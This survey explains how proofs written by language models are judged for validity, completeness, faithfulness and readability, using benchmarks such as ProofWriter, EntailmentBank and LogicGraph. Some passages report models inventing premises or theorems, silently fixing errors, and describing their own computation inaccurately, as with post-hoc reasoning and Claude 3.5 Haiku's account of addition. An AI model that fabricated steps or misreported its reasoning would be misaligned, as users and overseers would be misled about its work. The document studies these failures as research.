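# Proofs written by language models: whether they are faithful and readable, and how their correctness is judged

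## What a written proof is and the ways it can fail

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true, given other statements that its readers already accept. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from huge collections of text, and they can write proofs. A natural-language proof mixes ordinary sentences with mathematical notation and is written for a human reader. Researchers have tested models on proofs ranging from simple logic puzzles about who is kind and who is blue to research problems with no published solution. In each test, somebody has to decide what counts as a correct proof, which is harder than checking the answer to an arithmetic problem.

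### Deduction and the valid step

Deduction is reasoning by valid steps from premises, the statements it starts from. A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever the statements it relies on are true. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained a model on deduction puzzles. In one of them, Charlie is blue and big. Anyone blue is kind, kind people are young, and anyone both big and young is quiet. The proof that Charlie is quiet takes three steps. Charlie is blue, so Charlie is kind. Charlie is kind, so Charlie is young. Charlie is big and young, so Charlie is quiet. A reader can check that each step is valid without knowing whether blue people really are kind.

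Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, think the common view that deduction only repeats what the premises already contain is misleading as an account of what people learn from proofs. They accept it only in the narrow sense that any situation that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. Before Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1995, mathematicians only suspected that the theorem was true. The proof gave them both grounds for believing it and an explanation for it.

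Those grounds are missing when a bad argument reaches a true conclusion. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) gives this faulty proof of Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime number. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) Suppose there is a largest prime, N. Let M be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N, plus one. No whole number from 2 to N divides M. Therefore M is prime, and since M is larger than N, this is a contradiction.

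The theorem is true, but the step introduced by "therefore" is invalid. With N = 5 the recipe gives M = 121, which is not divisible by 2, 3, 4 or 5 but is still not prime, since 121 = 11 × 11. A small change repairs the proof: M must have some prime factor, and that factor must be larger than N, which already contradicts the choice of N. But a reader who knew the theorem and only skimmed the argument could easily miss the error.

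### Formal derivations and ordinary proofs

The strictest definition of a proof comes from the German mathematician David Hilbert, who wanted in the 1920s to show that mathematics was free of contradictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program*, he planned to turn proofs into derivations from axioms by fixed rules, so that mathematicians could study the derivations themselves. *The Foundations of Mathematics* (Hilbert, 1927) allows only one form of inference, which derives T from a formula S and the formula S ⇒ T (read "S implies T"). Each premise must be an axiom, the end formula of an earlier inference, or the result of substitution in one of these. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates this as a list of statements in which each entry is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries by that rule.

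Hilbert's first two axioms suffice for a tiny example. They are A ⇒ (B ⇒ A) and (A ⇒ (A ⇒ B)) ⇒ (A ⇒ B). With A in place of B, they yield a formal derivation:

1. A ⇒ (A ⇒ A), from the first axiom
2. (A ⇒ (A ⇒ A)) ⇒ (A ⇒ A), from the second axiom
3. A ⇒ A, from lines 1 and 2

In Hilbert's system, it takes three lines to prove that a statement implies itself. Such proofs are tedious, but a program can check every line mechanically. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article with its proofs written in this system.

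The proofs mathematicians submit leave a good deal out. *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics Organized as a Network* (2018) describes a traditional style in which notation may be ambiguous, assumptions may go unstated and the argument may have logical gaps, all of which the reader has to sort out. A formal version of the same proof can be much larger. DeDeo and Duede compared two versions of the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a recent result in additive combinatorics. The ordinary proof has about 13,000 words and seventeen labelled statements. The version for Lean, a program that checks proofs in a formal language, has at least 910 declarations, the nearest equivalent to labelled statements.

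*Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) relays the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between steps that an author has worked through but leaves out because the intended audience will not need them, and gaps that remain because the author never checked every step. Sometimes, in exceptional cases, no other mathematician had checked every step either, yet the community accepted the proof. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and concluded that refereeing keeps down the number of certain deliberate gaps.

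The same tolerance may not suit a language model. A mathematician who writes "a short calculation shows" has usually done the calculation, but a model can write the phrase without having done one. For marking purposes, a gap is therefore a missing justification that a competent reader could not supply as routine. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) turns this idea into a procedure in which a checker takes one step at a time and tries to write a longer derivation of the same assertion by the same route. A failed attempt is only grounds for suspecting the step, since the checker may be at fault.

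Many philosophers hold that an ordinary proof is correct because a formal derivation corresponds to it. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, review several forms of this "Standard View". For Yacin Hamami, a proof is rigorous if someone could routinely translate it into a formal proof. Jeremy Avigad requires only that it could be turned into one with enough work. For Jody Azzouni, an ordinary proof serves to convince other mathematicians that a derivation exists. Weatherall and Wolfson think the dependence runs the other way, because logicians designed their formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already found good. The fit between the two is therefore a success for logic, not an explanation of why the arguments are good. They grant that when a proof resists formalisation, something is usually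 wrong with it.

DeDeo and Duede make a narrower point that matters more to anyone marking proofs. A formal derivation of a theorem confirms the theorem, but it confirms a particular written proof only if it also follows that proof's steps. For example, Lean can check a correct proof of Euclid's theorem without making the bad argument about M any better.

### The properties that tests measure

A proof is valid if all its steps are valid. A valid proof is complete if it also has no gaps and its conclusion is the statement the task asked for.

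"Faithful" has two meanings in this literature, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that many researchers confuse them. In one sense, a proof is faithful to the premises when it uses only the given facts, the given rules and accepted results, and represents them correctly. A proof that listed "Charlie is young" among the given facts would fail, because Erin is the only person described as young in that puzzle's given facts.

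In the other sense, a proof is faithful when it reflects how the model actually reached its conclusion. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from validity, since a model may rely on exactly the steps it writes down and those steps may still be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a faithful explanation identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors combined to produce the output, though it need not spell out every internal computation. It also lists logical soundness as a criterion, but relaxes it because a model can itself reason badly. The distinction in *Measuring AI Reasoning* is easier to work with, because it allows a proof that accurately records the model's mistaken reasoning to count as faithful.

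A model can explain its answer with a valid method that doesn't match how it computed the answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method correctly gives 95, but the model's description left out the lookup.

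Statement match means that a theorem in ordinary language and its counterpart in a formal language have the same meaning. DeDeo and Duede recall an early attempt to formalise the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about primes, in the proof assistant Isabelle. The formal proof followed the written one, but no number satisfied its definition of "prime", so the result held only because it applied to no numbers. Mathematicians look for such mistakes by testing definitions on specific cases, which builds confidence but doesn't give certainty.

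Readability is how easily the intended reader can follow the text. Some marking schemes score it separately, as "exposition". It varies independently of correctness. For example, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, has produced a valid Lean proof of Euclid's theorem, but DeDeo and Duede report that the steps a person might take are hard to make out on the surface. Philosophers disagree about whether an argument that nobody can follow counts as a proof.

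### One theorem in five versions

An easy theorem is enough to show how these properties differ. The sum of two odd integers is even, where an integer is even if it equals 2k for some integer k, and odd if it equals 2k + 1. Here is a complete proof.

> Let x and y be odd. Then x = 2m + 1 and y = 2n + 1 for some integers m and n. So x + y = 2m + 2n + 2 = 2(m + n + 1). Since m + n + 1 is an integer, x + y is even.

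The next version reaches the same conclusion through an invalid step.

> Let x and y be odd. Then there is an integer m with x = 2m + 1 and y = 2m + 1. So x + y = 4m + 2 = 2(2m + 1), which is even.

Using the same letter, m, for both odd numbers makes them equal, so the argument proves only that twice an odd number is even. It doesn't cover 3 and 5, for example, because no single m gives both. The argument's only premise is the definition of "odd", which is correct, and the mistake is in the inference from it.

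A proof can also go quiet at the decisive point.

> Let x and y be odd, so x = 2m + 1 and y = 2n + 1 for some integers m and n. It follows that x + y is even.

Nothing here is false, and the last step is valid, because the conclusion must be true if x and y have that form. But the proof omits the reason the conclusion follows. In a research paper, nobody would object to this omission, and most readers would not notice it. For someone who has just learned the definitions of odd and even, however, the whole point of the exercise is to write the missing line. Whether an omission counts as a gap depends on the reader and the task, which is one reason markers can disagree about the same text.

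The following version leans on a theorem that does not exist.

> By a standard result, any two odd integers differ by a multiple of 4. So x = y + 4k for some integer k, and x + y = 2y + 4k = 2(y + 2k), which is even.

The "standard result" in this proof is made up, since 3 and 5 differ by 2. Every step follows from the one before, with nothing left out, so a marker who checked only the algebra would pass the proof.

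For the last version, suppose a model tries 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, sees an even number each time, and settles on "even" without a general reason. It then writes out the complete proof above, word for word. The text is as good mathematically as before, but it doesn't record how the model reached its conclusion. People often work the same way, guessing from examples and looking for a proof afterwards.

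| Version | All steps valid | Complete | Faithful to the premises | Faithful to the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof, derived as written | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One letter for both numbers | no | no | yes | depends on what the model did |
| Missing calculation | yes | no | yes | depends on what the model did |
| Invented theorem | yes | yes, if one grants the theorem | no | depends on what the model did |
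| Complete proof, written after a guess | yes | yes | yes | no |

If a model did treat the two odd numbers as equal when working out the answer, the proof that uses one letter for both is faithful to the process but invalid. The proof written after the guess is valid but unfaithful. Its text is identical to that of the proof whose steps the model did follow, so a reader cannot tell them apart. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point about chains of reasoning in general, which can be consistent whether the model reasoned step by step or explained its answer afterward. To determine which happened, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by altering a step and checking whether the conclusion changes.

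### Why a correct final answer is not enough

Many well-known tests of mathematical ability are final-answer benchmarks, which check only a number, formula or label. The theorem might appear on such a test as the question "Is the sum of two odd integers always even?", with "yes" in the answer key. All five versions would score full marks. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that matching an answer against a key compares answers, and taking a majority vote over several attempts measures agreement among answers. Neither shows that the reasoning is valid or that the answer follows from it.

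A model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question much more easily than an answer that is a long number. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model's training text may also have included a test question, or many like it, so the model can answer from memory or familiar patterns. Barez and colleagues describe a kind of error that checking against an answer key would miss, because the model corrects it without saying so. In their example, the model calculates the longest side of a right triangle as 16 instead of 13, but a few lines later adds 13 to the other two sides and gets the correct perimeter.

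Arkoudas and Batzoglou object to judging a model by its final answers alone because right answers reached for wrong reasons inflate scores, and because mathematicians normally reject a result that rests on faulty reasoning even when the number is correct. They do not object to shortcuts as such. For example, two colours suffice for a network exactly when it contains no loop of odd length, and a model that knows this theorem can use it to answer a colouring question soundly. But the score gives little evidence of whether the model could have reasoned its way there. Experts can measure how far answer scores and proof scores diverge by marking both on the same problems.

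A program with an answer key can mark thousands of answers in seconds, without dispute over the marks. This does not work for a task that begins "prove that", because the task already states the conclusion and only the argument is left to mark.

Researchers now use four kinds of judge for that job:

- A program can compare a proof with known correct ones, as Tafjord and colleagues did, or apply fixed rules to it line by line, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou do.
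- A human expert reads the argument and decides whether it holds, often with a marking scheme, a list for that particular problem of what earns and loses points.
- A model grader is a language model that scores or accepts proofs; Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use one to propose possible errors and then to decide whether each is imaginary, minor or serious enough to sink the proof.
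- A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal version, and somebody still has to confirm that this version states the same theorem and follows the same argument as the written one.

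## Proofs from stated facts and rules, checked by a program

A program can grade a proof on its own if the test specifies in advance everything the proof may use. Researchers do this with puzzles like the one about Charlie, in which only a short list of facts and rules can serve as premises. Most of these tests build on RuleTaker, a 2020 dataset by Peter Clark, Oyvind Tafjord and Kyle Richardson, in which a model only had to label a conclusion true or false. Several later tests also require the proof.

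### A puzzle and its proof tree

Here is a puzzle in the RuleTaker style:

- Fact 1: Anne is cold.
- Fact 2: Anne is kind.
- Fact 3: Bob is round.
- Rule 1: If someone is cold then they are rough.
- Rule 2: If someone is rough and kind then they are quiet.
- Rule 3: Quiet people are smart.
- Rule 4: Round people are cold.

The question is whether Anne is smart. She is, and the proof takes three steps. In the tree below, each statement follows from the ones indented beneath it, with the supporting fact or rule named in brackets.

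```
Anne is smart              (Rule 3)
└── Anne is quiet          (Rule 2)
    ├── Anne is kind       (Fact 2)
    └── Anne is rough      (Rule 1)
        └── Anne is cold   (Fact 1)
```

The depth of a proof is the number of rules on its longest branch, which is three here. This proof does not use Fact 3 or Rule 4. Researchers call such sentences distractors.

A model writes its proof as a string of labels, together with intermediate conclusions such as "Anne is rough". A program then rebuilds the proof tree and compares it with a known correct one. Suppose the model omits Fact 2 and derives "Anne is quiet" from "Anne is rough" and Rule 2 alone. Everything in the proof is true, including the answer. But Rule 2 covers only people who are both rough and kind, so the step is invalid as written, and an all-or-nothing score gives the proof zero.

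### Whole proofs and single inferences

For ProofWriter, Tafjord and colleagues built five sets of about 100,000 questions each. The sets are named D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5, after the depth of the deepest proof that any of their questions needs. A program generated the puzzles from small logic programs and translated them into English with templates. The puzzles are small enough to list every possible proof of each answer, though some D5 questions have more than 3,000 proofs. A generated proof scores 1 if it exactly matches one of the listed proofs and 0 otherwise.

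The researchers then trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, to write proofs in two ways. The all-at-once version reads the puzzle and writes the answer and the whole proof. The iterative version writes a single inference, adds its conclusion to the list of facts and repeats until it finds nothing more to infer. On Anne's puzzle, it should derive that she is rough, quiet and smart, and also that Bob is cold and rough, even though the question is only whether Anne is smart. After the model has finished, the software looks for "Anne is smart" among the conclusions and assembles its proof from the inferences that led to it.

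When trained on proofs up to depth five, the all-at-once version gave the right result on 97.2% of D5 questions, including those with no proof to find, and on 89.3% of those at depth five. It did much worse when trained only on proofs up to depth three. The table gives the percentages correct for both versions when neither had trained on questions deeper than depth three.

| Depth of proof | All at once: answer | All at once: proof | Iterative: answer | Iterative: proof |
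|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2 | 93.4 | 99.7 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 69.9 | 99.7 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 27.4 | 98.9 | 87.8 |

These figures come from puzzles in which anything unprovable counts as false. In a variant that also allows the answer "unknown", the all-at-once version answered 93.7% of the depth-five questions correctly but gave correct proofs for only 35.1%. PRover, an earlier system, had a similar gap even at depths it had trained on, with 99.3% of answers and 65.1% of proofs correct at depth five. Checking only the answers would have missed most of the failed proofs.

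The iterative version stays accurate because it only has to infer one step at a time, however deep the final proof is. It also did better on hand-written rules about birds and electric circuits, with 97.0% of proofs correct against 84.5%. But it wastes work by proving everything it can before it looks for the one conclusion it needs. *FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022) reduced that waste by using separate models to choose a rule, choose the facts and draw the conclusion. This design also makes the proof determine the answer.

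ProofWriter's depth labels are sound. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, calculated which steps a solver cannot avoid and found that these make up 93% of the shortest proofs. But the puzzles are narrow. Between 85% and 90% of their facts are never used, and the depth-five questions have only 42 combinations of required rule types among them. High scores on ProofWriter are therefore evidence about a small family of arguments.

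### School science and the four scores

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, used school science questions instead of templates. Their dataset, EntailmentBank, has 1,840 trees, each showing how the answer to a multiple-choice question follows from general facts. Three trained annotators wrote the trees, spending about 20 minutes on each question. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps.

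One step starts from the facts that an animal needs warmth to survive as winter arrives and that thick fur can keep things warm. The annotator concludes that thick fur can keep things warm as winter arrives. This is sensible but not strictly valid, since the two facts don't rule out fur that stops keeping things warm in winter. The annotators accepted conclusions that a person would typically infer, so a "correct" proof here meets a looser test than one in ProofWriter.

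A program compares each generated tree with the annotator's tree in four ways:

- The leaf score checks whether the proof starts from the right sentences.
- The step score checks whether each step combines the right inputs.
- The intermediate score uses a text-similarity model to check whether the conclusions along the way mean roughly what the annotator's do.
- The whole-proof score is 1 if all of these are perfect and 0 otherwise.

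The leaf, step and intermediate scores also come in a graded form called F1, which balances the share of the model's items that are right against the share of the reference items the model found. The Anne proof that forgets Fact 2 uses four of the five sentences it needs and nothing else, so its leaf F1 is 89%. Two of its three steps have the right inputs, so its step F1 is 67%, but its whole-proof score is 0.

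When T5 received only the sentences it needed, it got 35.3% of whole proofs right. With 15 to 20 distractors mixed in, it got 25.6% right, largely because it chose exactly the right sentences in only 48.8% of cases, down from 89.4%. When it had to work from a large collection of science facts, it got 2.9% right. Accuracy with distractors also fell sharply as proofs got longer, from 79.3% for one-step proofs to 17.9% for two-step proofs and zero for the 79 proofs with five or more steps.

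### Valid proofs that do not match the reference

Some of that collapse comes from the scoring. A model might write, "Anne is cold and kind, so by Rules 1 and 2 she is quiet. Quiet people are smart, so she is smart." This proof is valid and uses the right sentences, but the reference tree includes "Anne is rough" as an intermediate step, so the model's first step doesn't match the reference and the whole proof scores 0. Dalvi and colleagues read 50 generated trees from the task without distractors and judged 58% of them correct, where the program had accepted about 35%. The steps of a longer proof can be grouped in more ways, so the program probably undercounts correct proofs most when they are long.

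The number of alternative proofs depends on which kinds of inference are allowed. Juran and colleagues consider a chain of five if-then rules. If a solver may only apply rules to facts, the chain has one proof. If it may also merge rules, such as combining "cold people are rough" and "rough people are loud" into "cold people are loud", there are 42 minimal proofs, and no single step appears in all of them. To account for alternative proofs, ProofWriter lists every proof in advance, which is possible only for small puzzles with a fixed kind of step.

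The reference proof may also be flawed. ProverQA is a newer set of logic puzzles whose reference proofs have all passed a theorem prover, yet Juran and colleagues found that in 54% of its hard problems, the reference cites premises that the conclusion doesn't need. A shorter, better proof would not match such a reference. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) describes how derivations that people wrote for another dataset, FOLIO, were translated into logic and checked. A failed check does not prove that the person reasoned badly, because earlier work found errors in FOLIO's logical annotations.

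### Searching for a better proof

Models given the conclusion to prove often invent a step that leads to it. In one EntailmentBank example, the target was that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The premises were general facts about the phases of the moon and didn't mention June, but Dalvi and colleagues' model, EntailmentWriter, concluded from them that the new moon would occur 28 days after June 2.

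Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, tried to prevent this with a system called NLProofS. One model proposes possible next steps. A second, the verifier, rates how likely each step is to be valid. It learned from correct steps and from spoiled copies of them, for example with a premise missing. The system averages the verifier's rating with the first model's own confidence to get a score for the step. A given fact scores 1, and any later statement u scores

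score(u) = min(score of the step that produced u, scores of the statements that step uses).

A proof's score is the lowest score among its steps. If the three steps in Anne's proof scored 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9, the proof would score 0.6. The system starts from one quick attempt, proposes new steps from various partial proofs, and keeps a step if it adds a new statement or raises the score of an existing one. It stops when a round of proposals changes nothing.

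On EntailmentBank with distractors, NLProofS got 33.3% of proofs entirely right, against 20.9% for the version of EntailmentWriter built on a T5 model of the same size. The search does not seem to account for the whole gain. Yang and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their system, and the table gives the percentage of proofs that were perfect on each score.

| System | Leaves | Steps | Intermediate conclusions | Whole proof |
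|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 35.6 | 22.9 | 28.5 | 20.9 |
| Yang and colleagues' own all-at-once version | 45.6 | 29.7 | 32.2 | 27.1 |
| One step at a time, no search | 56.5 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 31.8 |
| NLProofS, with search | 58.8 | 34.4 | 37.8 | 33.3 |

The system had half of the 12.4-point gain before it did anything step by step. Search added 1.5 points, about as much as the results varied between training runs. It may have helped more than this suggests, because matching against a reference gives no credit for a valid step that the annotator didn't write. When the researchers read 100 steps from each system, they judged 43% of EntailmentWriter's steps valid, compared with 65% of the new system's steps without search and 77% with it. The samples are small enough that the size of the difference between the last two is uncertain.

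The researchers also tested the verifier and the proposing model separately, giving each the benefit of the reference proof. A verifier that recognised the reference steps improved whole-proof accuracy by only 0.8 points. Accuracy rose by 29 points when the proposing model always had the correct next steps among its suggestions, so proposing the right step was the harder part.

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

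*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduces PrOntoQA, a dataset for testing separately whether a model makes valid proof steps and whether it chooses useful ones. Each puzzle describes a small hierarchy of categories and their properties (an ontology) and asks whether some individual has a given property. The main version uses invented words such as "wumpus", so a model cannot answer from memory. A fixed grammar generates all the sentences, and a program uses the same grammar to parse each sentence of the model's answer into a logical formula and test whether it follows from the earlier ones.

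In a version with real words, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and no carnivore is herbivorous. The task is to show that Fae is not herbivorous. The program classes each step in three respects:

- Validity. "Fae is a carnivore" follows strictly, by applying a stated rule to a stated fact. "Cats are mammals" follows only if one may merge two rules, and Saparov and He call such steps broadly valid. "Every carnivore is a cat" does not follow at all.
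- Atomicity. Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" skips a step, which is allowed but noted.
- Usefulness. Once the model has "Fae is a carnivore", the step to "Fae is a mammal" is valid but misleading, because it leaves the path to the goal.

Saparov and He tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT on 400 puzzles per condition, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Only the strongest model beat chance. On five-step puzzles with invented words, 93.2% of that model's steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. Its accuracy fell to chance when such a puzzle listed its sentences in the reverse of the order the proof needed.

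In the failed proofs, the first departure from the reference proof was usually a valid but misleading step. When more than one valid step was available, the model sometimes took a wrong branch, and the longer it followed that branch, the less likely it was to return to the right one. Saparov and He describe this as a failure of planning.

They also found that the share of right answers correlated well with the share of right proofs, and concluded that answers were a fair measure of reasoning on this dataset. That holds for their most lenient measure, which accepts a proof if any chain of valid steps links premises to conclusion, even if other steps are invalid. Under their strictest measure, the shares of right answers and right proofs diverged, as they did for PRover.

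### Reasoning models on newer puzzles

Reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, can solve the old puzzles easily. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 answered all 500 of PrOntoQA's hardest five-step questions correctly, and about 77% of the questions in FLD, a set of puzzles with proofs of up to 19 steps. Those scores cover only the answers, so the researchers also check whether every step of the reasoning is valid, applies a single rule, and is used in a later step. A language model makes the first two checks, and it was right more than 98% of the time on 200 steps that people also checked. The third check replaces PrOntoQA's test of usefulness and doesn't need a reference proof. It is weaker than that test, because when a wrong turn runs for several steps, every step but the last is used in a later one and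 so passes.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, use a checking method that can accept any valid proof. Their 900 English puzzles have between 2 and 19 proofs each, with an average depth of six. A language model translates each written step into logic, and Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, checks that the step follows from the premises it cites and that the conclusion follows from the premises used overall. This method agreed with human experts on 95.2% of proofs, compared with 83.9% for the best language model that judged proofs directly when given a reference.

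Wu and colleagues asked each model for as many different proofs as it could find.

| Model | Puzzles with at least one valid proof (%) | Written proofs that were valid (%) | Known proofs found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1 | 90.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91.2 | 76.9 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 88.0 | 77.0 | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning version | 61.7 | 47.8 | 15.7 |
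| o3 | 58.3 | 50.8 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6 | 9.7 | 6.0 |

These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced most of them. The first column sets a low bar, because one good proof among several bad ones is enough. Scores vary surprisingly widely for models of similar age. Wu and colleagues class GPT-5.1 as a general model here, not a reasoning model, which may partly explain its score. The fixed answer template may also have affected it.

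The models made most of their errors in deduction rather than in reading the puzzle. They drew conclusions that didn't follow, or cited only some of the premises they needed. Wu and colleagues think a model that can't find a route to the conclusion tends to make up an intermediate claim that gets it there. Making up a claim is more like the new moon in June example than the valid but aimless steps of 2022.

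Success on LogicGraph declined steadily as proofs got longer. Juran and colleagues built puzzles in which every step is unavoidable and asked models only for the label, so their results cover answers rather than proofs. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, fell from 90% on puzzles with one to three required steps to 13% on those with 13 or more, even at high reasoning effort. Google's Gemma 4 31B fell only from 100% to 95%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors. The typical gpt-oss error was a claim that a premise was missing, but the premise was there in every case the researchers traced by hand.

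*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports that, on English proof-planning puzzles with a set number of branches at each fork, reasoning models did well up to a certain depth and then failed abruptly. So planning is still a weakness, but it takes larger puzzles to expose it.

Small differences in reliability also become larger over long proofs. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) covers derivations from SNOMED CT, a medical terminology written in a formal language. In one setting, OpenAI's o4-mini got 97% of steps and 93% of whole derivations right, while a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output got 49% and 14%. The derivations by o4-mini averaged about eight steps. If its errors had been independent, only about 80% of the derivations would have been entirely correct, so the errors must have clustered in a few of them.

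**Distractors.** Irrelevant sentences lowered T5's score on EntailmentBank by about ten points. Juran and colleagues found that more premises lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy, separately from the number of steps. Gemma 4 made too few errors to show this effect. *CogniLoad* (2025) introduces puzzles in which the experimenter can set the ratio of relevant to irrelevant statements, which is a cleaner way to study distractors.

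**Counterfactual premises.** Saparov and He also tested false ontologies, with statements such as "all mammals are cats". InstructGPT did slightly worse on these than on invented words. It did much better when the ontology was true, and then five steps were no harder than three, since it could skip steps using what it already knew. Part of the score on any test with realistic premises may therefore come from recall. Newer tests tend to avoid this problem. For example, the puzzles in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) are in a programming language, partly to keep prior knowledge out. As a result, it is less clear whether current models still reason worse, step by step, from premises they know to be false than how they cope with depth.

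### From puzzles to ordinary proofs

These puzzles give researchers a great deal of control. They can generate new puzzles that no model has seen, change the depth while holding other things fixed, and find the exact step where a proof goes wrong. Arkoudas and Batzoglou take this control furthest in ProofGrid, a set of tasks in a minimal formal notation. Their checker tolerates small notation errors and reports the first real error. On a basic proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22%. They also found that models often write a step in a proof but reject the same inference when shown it by itself, which few tests with only one kind of task could reveal.

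However, a puzzle in English also tests how a model interprets the wording, so some apparent errors in deduction may be reasonable readings of odd English. General rules in FLD×2, a successor to FLD, often use "something", as in "Something that is cold is rough". Models tended to read this as a claim about one particular thing. When Juran and colleagues replaced "something" with "everything" without changing the logic, accuracy rose by 7 points for gpt-oss-120b and 5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both effects are borderline because the margins of error are wide.

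High scores on these puzzles don't carry over easily to mathematics. PrOntoQA needs a single kind of inference, and LogicGraph uses seven basic forms of argument. A mathematician has many more possible next steps at each point, as Saparov and He acknowledge, and often has to come up with a definition or lemma. A mathematical proof can also draw on every accepted result in the field, so an invented theorem is much harder to spot than an invented fact in a puzzle. The puzzles also don't test judgement about which steps a proof may skip, because the scoring rules settle that in advance.

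There is some evidence that the weaknesses carry over to real mathematical proofs. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* includes a test on NaturalProofs, a collection of such proofs. The researchers altered some of them and asked models whether each proof was correct and, if not, which line was wrong. Accuracy dropped abruptly on deeper proofs, much as it had on the artificial puzzles. But the test measured how well models check proofs, which is a different task from writing them. To mark a new proof of an olympiad problem, a program would need a list of every acceptable proof or a reliable translation into logic, and for most such problems people still have to read the argument.

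## Tests of whether the proof reflects how the model reached its conclusion

A model could settle on "smart" straight away, perhaps from the wording of the rules, and only then write the valid three-step proof that Anne is smart. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls it "post-hoc reasoning" when a model has its answer before it writes any reasoning.

This order doesn't make the proof worse as mathematics, but it matters to anyone who treats the proof as evidence about the model. Someone who believes the three steps produced the answer will expect the model to solve a similar puzzle about Bob, and someone trying to explain a wrong answer will look for the faulty step. Both will be misled if the steps didn't influence the answer. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of recent papers using chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before its answer) also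 treat it as a way to interpret the model.

### Systems built so that the answer depends on the proof

One solution is to build a system that can reach its answer only through the written steps. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, divided the work among separately trained language models with 7 billion parameters each:

1. The selector reads the question and the available statements, and outputs the labels of the statements to use next. Software pastes in the statements themselves, so the selector can't invent one.
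2. The inference model sees only the selected statements, without the question, and writes one conclusion. The software adds this to the available statements.
3. The halter reads the question and the latest conclusion, and decides whether they are enough for an answer. If not, the cycle repeats, up to a limit, after which the system answers "unknown".
4. On multiple-choice questions, the halter then picks the option closest to the final conclusion, this time without the question.

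On Anne's puzzle, the selector might choose "Anne is cold" and "If someone is cold then they are rough". The inference model should then write "Anne is rough". It isn't given the question, so it can't jump to "Anne is smart" to suit it. Another model, the value function, scores partial chains so that a search can keep the best ones.

Creswell and Shanahan call a chain of reasoning valid if every step is valid and every selected statement is either given or an earlier conclusion. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for their system and for versions that write the whole proof at once.

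| System | ProofWriter, all depths | ProofWriter, depth 5 | EntailmentBank, no distractors | EntailmentBank, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof and answer together | 65.4 | 60.4 | 64.6 | 7.8 |
| Whole proof, then halter, with search | 85.4 | 56.8 | 82.9 | 76.2 |
| Selection and inference, no search | 78.3 | 38.4 | 72.4 | 55.9 |
| Selection and inference, with search | 88.1 | 63.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 |

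On problems with distractors, a system that wrote whole proofs performed best, but it made up facts on 40% of those problems. The selection-and-inference system made up almost no facts.

Creswell and Shanahan also checked whether the answers depended on the premises. When they swapped in statements from an unrelated EntailmentBank problem, the accuracy of their system without search fell from 72.4% to 9.4%, while the system that wrote proof and answer together still got 30.0%. On ProofWriter, they deleted the facts and left only the rules, which makes a valid proof impossible, but the accuracy of the proof-and-answer system fell by only 4.3 points.

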